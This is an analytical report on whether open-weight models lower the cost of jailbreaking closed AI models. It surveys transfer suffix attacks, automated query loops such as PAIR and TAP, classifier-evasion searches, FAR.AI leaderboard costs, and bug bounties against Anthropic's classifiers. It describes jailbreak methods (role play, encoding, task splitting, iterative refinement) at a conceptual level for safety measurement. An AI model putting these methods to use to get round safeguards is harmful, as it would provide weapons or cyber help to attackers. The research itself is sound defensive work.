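# Do open-weight models help attackers jailbreak closed AI models?

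## The question and the terms it needs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) of their flagship large language models on their own servers. Such models are called closed, or hosted, and users can reach them only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek V4, run it on their own hardware and alter it.

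Companies put safeguards around hosted models to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such help anyway. Open-weight models might make jailbreaks of closed models easier to find. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) raises the broadest form of this worry, that openness may lower the safety of all models because some attacks developed on open weights also work on other models, in some cases unrelated ones. The effect on closed models depends on what attackers could do without open weights.

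### How a company protects a hosted model

The innermost layer of defense is refusal training. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to decline harmful requests, including those disguised as harmless. This adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to refuse, but unusual wording can still get past that tendency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates such training as effective but adds that robustness problems persist.

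The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier reads the prompt first and can reject it before the main model computes a reply. An output classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that the reply adds context, so the same classifier can pass a prompt on its own but catch it when it also sees the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's production system, which includes classifiers that judge a whole exchange and probes that read signals from inside the model as it works. Classifiers cover only the harms their makers choose. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published a list of which cybersecurity harms the classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

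*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that some layers contribute much more than others. In its experiment, attacks succeeded 74% of the time on an undefended model. Five of six simpler safeguards, including a prompt that primed the model to refuse, did not change that rate by more than its margin of error. A separate classifier, or guard model, reduced it to 3%. Production systems may behave differently from this laboratory set-up, but if the pattern holds, the classifier is the layer an attacker most needs to beat.

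An attacker can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, so the outer layers of defense cover a user's activity over time. Companies monitor conversations for signs of misuse and close the accounts of people they catch. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse remains hard to detect this way. Still, each failed attempt on a hosted model leaves a record on the company's servers, and enough of them can lead the company to close the attacker's account.

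Some companies build all of this better than others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four flagship models for the research organisation FAR.AI and found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. Closed models therefore include both hard and easy targets, and an open model may be useful against one kind and pointless against the other.

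### What a download gives an attacker

Someone who attacks a hosted model has black-box access, meaning they can only send text and receive a reply or a block. Someone who has downloaded a model has white-box access to it, which includes its weights and gradients. A gradient measures how small changes in the input would raise or lower the probability of a particular output. An attacker can use gradients to search for a harmful input systematically instead of guessing. Zingg and colleagues cite work in which white-box attacks outperform the best black-box ones.

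The attacker can also practise in private on a downloaded model, with no account to lose, no company reading the logs, and no limit on the number of trials except computing power. Further training cheaply removes the model's refusals, and nobody can force a local user to keep an output filter switched on. The developer cannot recall the weights after release, so a vulnerable model stays available.

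These powers apply only to the downloaded model. The company keeps control of the closed model's weights, classifiers and monitoring. An open model can help against a closed one only if something learned on the open model also works on the closed one.

### Where the worry came from

In July 2023, carrying an attack over from open models to closed ones looked surprisingly easy. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to search for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that a user appends to a harmful request. They ran the search on small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then sent the suffixes to commercial models whose weights they could not access.

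Researchers call this a transfer attack. The attacker develops the attack on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. Transfer is the attack's success on a model other than the one it was developed on. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that models trained on similar data with similar objectives learn similar mappings from input to output, even when their internal representations look quite different. In their account, text attacks can transfer because they work through the input, which the models share. When they instead optimized attacks on a language model's internal representations, the attacks broke that model but mostly failed on others.

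The table gives the transfer rates that Zou and colleagues measured over 388 harmful requests. The middle column shows the rates for a single suffix developed on Vicuna and Guanaco models together. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked.

| Target (2023) | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
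| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The models tested are more than three years old, so the result isn't direct evidence about the layered systems of 2026. Even then, success rates varied widely, from 86.6% on GPT-3.5 to 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models did badly partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it an unusually good stand-in for them. Some of the success also came from manual rewording. For the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds each rewording the human-readable part and got nearly all of them through.

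### Four ways an open model can help

Gradient search is only one use of a downloaded model. An attacker might use it in any of these ways:

1. As a surrogate for gradient search, in the manner of Zou and colleagues.
2. As a practice target for worded attacks. The attacker writes ordinary-language jailbreaks, tries them privately on the open model and sends only the promising ones to the closed model.
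3. As an attacker model, a language model that writes and revises jailbreak attempts. Here the open model's weaknesses don't matter; what counts is that it writes well and, with its refusals gone, does whatever the attacker asks.
4. As a replacement. The attacker leaves the closed model alone and puts the harmful request to the open one.

Replacement involves no jailbreak at all, but it affects how much a jailbreak of the closed model is worth.

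### What a success rate measures

Most of the evidence on these uses is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rates mostly can't be compared with one another.

Success rates are hard to compare partly because studies allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 sampled replies per request, the 31% from a single reply. If one try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. To test how much repetition alone achieves, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smallest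 Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The requests came from a study in which the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks scored 88%, though that study used a different judge of success. The number of tries also matters within a single paper in the table above, where going from one suffix to four nearly doubles the success rate on GPT-3.5.

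The requests also differ between studies, and some are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests in that set meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

Then someone, or more often another language model, has to judge whether each reply counts as a success. Suppose the true success probability is α. A judge that recognizes real successes at rate TPR, and wrongly passes failures at rate FPR, will report on average

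$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Equally vulnerable models get different scores unless the judge's two error rates are the same for every target. In one worked example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Judges can also refuse to score a reply, as the grading model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did for 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured ASR by 7 to 9 points for each defence.

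A prompt that gets past an input classifier may still fail, because the model behind it may refuse or give a useless answer. So an ASR against a bare model, an evasion rate against a classifier and an ASR against a full commercial product are three different measurements. Comparisons within a single study that uses the same requests and the same judge are much more reliable than comparisons across studies, though the judge may still err more on one target or one kind of attack.

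A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker only has to search for it once. Studies define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Among 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They excluded all attacks that adapt to the target through iterative search, with or without gradients, so finding none for the last two models is not evidence about how they respond to such attacks.

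### Marginal uplift and capability gain

A high ASR for an attack that uses an open model does not show that the open model helped, because the attacker might have done as well without it. Marginal uplift is how much open weights make a jailbreak cheaper, more likely to succeed or harder to detect, compared with the best method that doesn't use them.

Let *C*(*r*) be the expected cost of one successful jailbreak by route *r*. It includes money, labour and the price of getting caught, such as lost accounts. If independent tries cost 20 dollars each and one in 50 works, the expected cost is 1,000 dollars, so a low success rate and a high price per try end up on the same scale. Let *R* be the set of all routes and *R*₀ the routes that use no open weights. These include jailbreaks that people write by hand and query-only attacks, which are automated searches that learn only from the closed target's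 replies or blocks. Marginal uplift is then

$$U = \min_{r \in R_0} C(r) \; - \; \min_{r \in R} C(r)$$

*U* can't be negative, because *R* contains everything in *R*₀. It is zero unless the cheapest route uses an open model. It also can't exceed the first term, so open weights can add little where a closed model is cheap to break by hand. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search at about 58 dollars. If that search can run without open weights, as seems likely, uplift against Grok 4.5 is at most about 58 dollars for an attacker who already has such a toolkit. If no route in *R*₀ works, the first term is infinite, and open weights could make an otherwise impossible attack possible. *U* also depends on the attacker, since a skilled jailbreaker and a beginner with a rented graphics card face different costs.

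Uplift concerns the price of getting in. Capability gain concerns what the attacker finds there: what a jailbroken closed model provides beyond the tools, open models included, that are already available. (Anthropic and several partner companies have put a measure of the same name first in a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, as Quartz (2026) reported.)

A jailbreak can damage the ability the attacker wants to use, for instance by forcing the model to work in a cipher. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Their preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task showed a mean loss of 40%, so the 7.7% figure may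 not extend to such tasks. Capability gain depends both on how much of the closed model's ability survives the jailbreak and on how good the alternatives are.

An invented example shows how uplift and capability gain can differ. An attacker wants help with 100 technical tasks. In the first case, the cheapest jailbreak without open weights costs 10,000 dollars, and searching on an open surrogate lowers that to 1,000, so uplift is 9,000 dollars. But the jailbroken closed model solves 60 of the tasks, and an open model with its refusals removed solves the same 60, so capability gain is zero and the attacker has no reason to use the closed model. In the second case, a query-only attack costs 1,000 dollars and the best open-model route costs 5,000, so uplift is zero. But the jailbroken closed model solves 60 tasks and the best available alternative solves only 10, so capability gain is 50 tasks.

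The two quantities are not fully independent. Without open models, the jailbreak in the first case would cost 10,000 dollars again, but the attacker would also lose the free substitute and would now gain something by breaking into the closed model.

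## Automated attacks that only query the closed model

A query-only attack may be the cheapest way to jailbreak a closed model without using open weights. A program with an account on the closed model sends it prompts until one works.

### Propose, query, judge, revise

Most of these programs run the same loop. A language model acts as the attacker and writes a prompt, which the program sends to the closed model. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the reply contains the harmful help the attack is meant to get. If it doesn't, the attacker revises the prompt and the program sends the new version.

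*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced the best-known version, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). After each failure, the attacker model receives its own prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, and uses them to write a stronger prompt. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the work, PAIR found working prompts within twenty queries, over 250 times fewer than gradient search of the kind Zou and colleagues used. That comparison counts only queries, and it dates from 2023, when most targets had little protection beyond refusal training. PAIR also writes each prompt for a single request, so an attacker has to run the loop again for every new request unless an earlier prompt happens to work on it too.

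PAIR needs only black-box access to the attacker and target models, so either can be any language model with a public API. It therefore doesn't require open weights, although a hosted attacker model may refuse to write jailbreak prompts.

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) added branching and pruning to the loop in a method called TAP. The attacker model writes several revisions of each promising prompt instead of one. Before the revisions reach the target, an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request. Only the prompts with the best-scoring replies go on to the next round. Branching lets the attack try more wordings, while pruning saves queries to the target, each of which costs money and leaves a record.

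PAIR also starts a new search for every target. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a program that discovers attack strategies once and then reuses them on other models. Its two discovery runs took about 15 hours and $116 in API fees, with no rented graphics cards, and testing the results on another model cost $1 to $3. Judging made up 54% to 72% of the fees because three judge models scored every sample. An attacker who checks replies by eye, or with one cheap model, would pay less.

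### What the search learns from each attempt

PAIR and TAP need the target's full reply. The reply is informative because a refusal often includes a reason, and a partial answer shows that the prompt is close to working.

Other searches use token probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. With these, an attacker can tell when a small change of wording makes a refusal slightly less likely, even if the visible reply stays the same. This works only if the API returns the probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

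A classifier in front of the model reveals much less, typically only whether it blocked the attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* explains that such a classifier stops most earlier attack algorithms, because they need confidence scores, gradients or written feedback. A strong classifier blocks almost every attempt, so the program can't tell whether its last change brought it closer to succeeding.

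### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues composed every attack in advance and used the replies only to decide which attacks to keep, not to revise them. They call such attacks static. They considered iterative methods too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests.

Their toolkit contains 67 techniques: 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions to the framing, 17 ways of encoding or reformatting it, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. Most come from papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm and colleagues adapted them instead of copying, because providers patch widely shared prompts. The techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random ones on each model, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled by hand.

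To find the universal jailbreaks among these, they tested each attack in up to three rounds. They first tried it on 8 harmful requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72 and applied the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. Half of the requests are for specific technical content, which outside specialists reviewed, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

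| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than 14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the attacks that the red-teamer assembled were universal in at least one domain. Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful help even without a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues sent the 180 technical requests unaltered, ten times each, it did so at least once on 15 of them. None of the other three models did so on more than one request.

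The true counts are probably higher. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, the automated judges matched the human labels 89% of the time. They counted 2.3% of failures as successes and 23.6% of successes as failures. At those error rates, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured ASR of 75%. The judges must miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works very well, because otherwise so many expert attacks could hardly have reached 75%. Even so, a jailbreak needs a true success rate above 75% to pass.

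The search probably needs no open weights. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the test requests and grading rubrics, and other open models to rate the requests, since closed models often refused to. But an attacker brings their own requests, and the attacks are fixed constructions. So the upper limit of about $58 on marginal uplift against Grok 4.5 probably holds.

### How FAR.AI computes the price

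The $58 figure is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number found gives a total of about $3,700 for the search on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. They also have to make sure that it works reliably, and ten versions of one trick are easier to miss in a random search than ten separate tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second price, for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time:

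$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\cdot\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big]\,\cdot\,\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\,\cdot\,D$$

*c̄* is the average price of one attempt. The attacker first screens each candidate on *K*₁ = 8 requests. A share *s̄* of candidates passes and goes on to a full test of *K* = 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The bracket is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate. *N* is the number of candidates in the pool and *w_v* is the probability that candidate *v* passes both tests, so the fraction is the number of candidates the attacker expects to test. *D* is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates resemble one another.

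Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and one candidate in ten passes the screen. Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, which costs $1.75. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs $87.50, or $175 if the successes are so alike that *D* = 2.

The table shows this second price, in dollars, for the two models that broke.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
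|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | more than 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | more than 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends considerably on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at 24 dollars and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The second method puts it at 206 dollars, the highest of the four domains where jailbreaks succeeded. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variants of one idea, which only the second method corrects for. The models rank in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

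If no candidate works, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the price goes to infinity. In that case, Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 3, following a statistical rule of thumb that if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work is below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This gives the bound of $14,200. The bound is the same for every combination of model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't be used to rank them.

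Finding a universal jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, but finding none shows only that weaknesses of the kind searched for are rare. A model is therefore at least as weak as the leaderboard shows, and FAR.AI's announcement describes the clean results as "not a certificate of safety". Timm and colleagues expect the iterative attacks they left out to do best on the targets where static attacks make little progress. They also tested only direct chat, without tools or multi-step tasks. The price excludes labour, lost accounts and the cost of building the toolkit, so a beginner would pay more than 58 dollars.

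### Attacking classifiers that only block

UK AISI built one of the iterative attacks that the leaderboard left out. The attack is fully automated, and its only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each prompt. It produced reusable text that got harmful questions past two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. UK AISI then tested the text on difficult questions about biological misuse that the search had not used.

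| Target | Cost (dollars) | Queries | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | about 330 | 660,000 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with basic prompting strategies added | not given separately | not given separately | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | about 210 | 800,000 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The score measures how many of the specific technical details in a rubric appear in the answer, so it isn't an ASR as FAR.AI defines it. Without the attack, the average score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against them. OpenAI confirmed the same for automated attacks on its classifier that don't start from human-written examples.

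Each query cost a small fraction of a cent. FAR.AI's random search cost roughly ten cents per prompt, if its thousand attacks on 40 first-round requests account for most of the spending. Blocked prompts may explain part of the difference, since the main model writes no long reply to them. The API bill was the smallest part of what the attack required.

UK AISI spent months developing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI has not published the code or the attack text, and it withheld some details of the algorithm.

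The accounts were exempt from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated blocks on a standard account would probably get the user banned. It also recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries. A real attacker would have to keep replacing accounts or find a way to spread the traffic.

The attack also targeted only the classifier. To get past the main model's own refusals, UK AISI added a basic jailbreak that a person had found, so the full attack still needed some human work. This matters less than the other two conditions, because UK AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since developed specific countermeasures, so the same attack might cost more today.

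### Does the target matter more than the method?

FAR.AI's results suggest that the price of a query-only attack depends mainly on the target's safeguards. The same random search cost $58 per jailbreak on one model and more than $14,200, at least 245 times as much, on two models with stronger safeguards. Better attacks on the same target made a smaller difference. The red-teamer's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks about 12-fold on Grok 4.5 and about 26-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the red-teamer found none on the two models with stronger safeguards. The red-teamer also mostly exploited the same weak spots as the random search, since the two approaches' success rates were closely correlated across domains (rank correlation 0.93).

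For the two weak models, the attacker's method affects the cost of a jailbreak more than the choice of model does. By FAR.AI's second price, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs two to three times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in the same domain. An attacker who skips the cheap screen and gives every candidate the full test pays about five to eleven times as much on the same model.

Comparing biology with the other domains separates the effect of safeguards from other differences between companies. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each API rejected an unaltered request before the model generated anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected at least 97% of the biological requests and at most 3% of those in any other domain. Random search found universal jailbreaks in all the other domains but none in biology. The pattern was similar for Grok 4.5, whose API rejected over 80% of the biological requests, and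 no universal jailbreak was found in biology. A filter in front of the model probably explains these results, but other defences must also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected under 3% of the chemical requests, and none of the attacks was universal in that domain either.

Cisco's *proprietary problems* tests the claim on 15 closed models, using single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts over several turns. The adaptive attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Turning on reasoning mode, a single setting on the target's side, lowered the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points.

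But the method mattered in Cisco's tests too. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% with adaptive attacks for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reported a rise from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. A test that used only single prompts would have made all three models look much safer than they are. Amazon's three Nova models did better against the adaptive attacks than against single prompts. An attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't, so the two tests probably differ in more than the number of turns. A clean comparison of methods would also give each one the same number of calls to the target, as *Fair ASR* (2026) does for black-box jailbreaks.

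The success of automated attacks also depends on the kind of harm requested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Each model had at least one harm category where more than 10% of attempts succeeded, but these categories barely overlapped between models. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of the attempts about psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 was weaker on exploit development and ransomware, where success rates against both Fable models were near zero. Success rates differed more between models under persuasive attacks than under adaptive search. The comparisons aren't exact, because the study used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 and completed only part of one iterative campaign against Fable 5. They are still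 consistent with FAR.AI's search on Fable 5, which found nothing in weapons and cyber, areas where companies have concentrated their defences. The cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 in those areas is a poor guide to the cost in others.

Newer models have come out since FAR.AI's tests. OpenAI claims in its system card that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. An independent check comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company runs. By early December 2026 its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse covered 54 models. They give the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards:

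| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, though by a factor of two to four. This figure isn't comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single break achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, and Gray Swan uses attacks that people wrote in public competitions. Even with low success rates per attempt, 50 independent attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards about half the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests.

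UK AISI's attack is the main evidence that the cost of a jailbreak depends on the search method as well as the target. In UK AISI's experiments, random search fails even against basic classifiers, while the new method got past two of the strongest for a few hundred dollars in fees. The safeguards were the same and only the search had changed. Those fees can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's 14,200 dollars, because the targets, dates and standards of success differ. But for an attacker using known techniques, the cost depends largely on the target, and a new technique can reduce it sharply. UK AISI's attack still took months of expert work and required hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts that nobody would ban. Against targets this strong, an open-weight surrogate would help an attacker if it saved some of that work or moved some of those queries off the company's servers.

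## Jailbreaks written by people

A skilled person can also jailbreak a closed model by hand, typing prompts and reading the replies. This takes an account, experience and time but no open weights, so it is part of the baseline for measuring marginal uplift. The main requirement is labour, which several organisations have measured in hours.

### How a jailbreaker works

A jailbreaker first guesses which safeguard blocked the request. A refusal in the model's own words suggests that the model was trained to refuse something in the request, while a reply that stops partway suggests an output classifier. The jailbreaker then changes the prompt based on that guess and uses the next reply to check whether it was right. PAIR automates much the same process.

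Many jailbreak methods are public. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, surveyed the people who attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. The attackers reported familiar methods, such as role play, encoded text, gradually escalating conversations, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Some had other language models help them. Much of the skill lies in choosing and combining methods. For example, the combinations that FAR.AI's red-teamer chose worked far more often than random ones.

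A jailbreak written by a person is often a template with a slot for the request, and some templates still work on models released after the one they were written for. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks already known to the bounty operator 0DIN still worked on newer Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks persist. Even so, the drop from 130 to 11 suggests that most old templates fail against a well-defended new model.

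One safety researcher's jailbreak from September 2025 gives a rough idea of how long it takes to make a template that works on several companies' models. The researcher adapted an existing prompt and got it working reliably on one model in two to three hours, not counting the earlier work on that prompt. Confirming that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time took about three days. The researcher later ran it on 23 models with 179 harmful requests. It succeeded every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost every time on Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models, but never on Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning turned off, answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests. A language model scored the replies, and each result comes from a single run.

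### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) timed its own experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on two leading systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes on the first system, using an attack that was already public. On the second, released six months later, an expert needed over 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. Davies (2025) added two more comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his UK AISI team's work.

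| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of harm (same model) | 10 minutes for other harms | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Company (recent models) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls attack time a rough metric. The figures come from a handful of attacks by one very experienced team, so while the gap between minutes and hours is too large to dismiss, the one between 5 and 7 hours means little. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one.

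Greater capability doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). The comparison between types of harm on a single model is stronger evidence, because the model's capability stays the same. Davies credits the companies' targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers. Attackers whose requests fall outside the areas of heavy investment may therefore need only minutes to jailbreak even a model with a reputation for security.

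UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the development times it reported for 2026 are still measured in hours. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model takes actions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity before release. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterward, but UK AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was.

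### The record against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of people attacking a strong defence. Anthropic also built that defence and supplied all of the figures, which depend partly on hours that attackers reported themselves.

The record starts with a prototype defence that Anthropic tested through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for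 example by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by padding the answer until it matched enough of the rubric. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it in that form.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four people then did, and Anthropic accepted one of their jailbreaks as universal and judged another borderline. The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week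 and didn't investigate accounts that kept setting them off.

The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues reported from later bounties, which tested four designs. A find is high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and it is a universal jailbreak if it gets the model to answer all eight at that level.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks | Time reported by finders |
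|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average per universal jailbreak |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average per high-risk find |
| Production system, with internal probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk find |

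The last design looks the strongest, but the evidence that it beats the oldest one is weak. If it were no better, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. The bounty's rules and some of its questions also changed between the two tests.

The hours reported by successful participants understate the effort a jailbreak takes because they leave out everyone who failed. On the production system, the person who made the only high-risk find reported spending 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The rule of thumb behind FAR.AI's price bound implies that if 1,736 hours yield no universal jailbreak, finding one probably takes at least 580 hours on average (1,736 divided by 3). That figure applies to the bounty's mix of participants, and the best experts are presumably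 much faster.

Some experts working outside the bounty programme succeeded where the bounty hunters had failed. They found universal jailbreaks for the design that pairs a classifier that needs little compute with a stronger one, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore shows that most capable people will fail, but a specialist team might still succeed.

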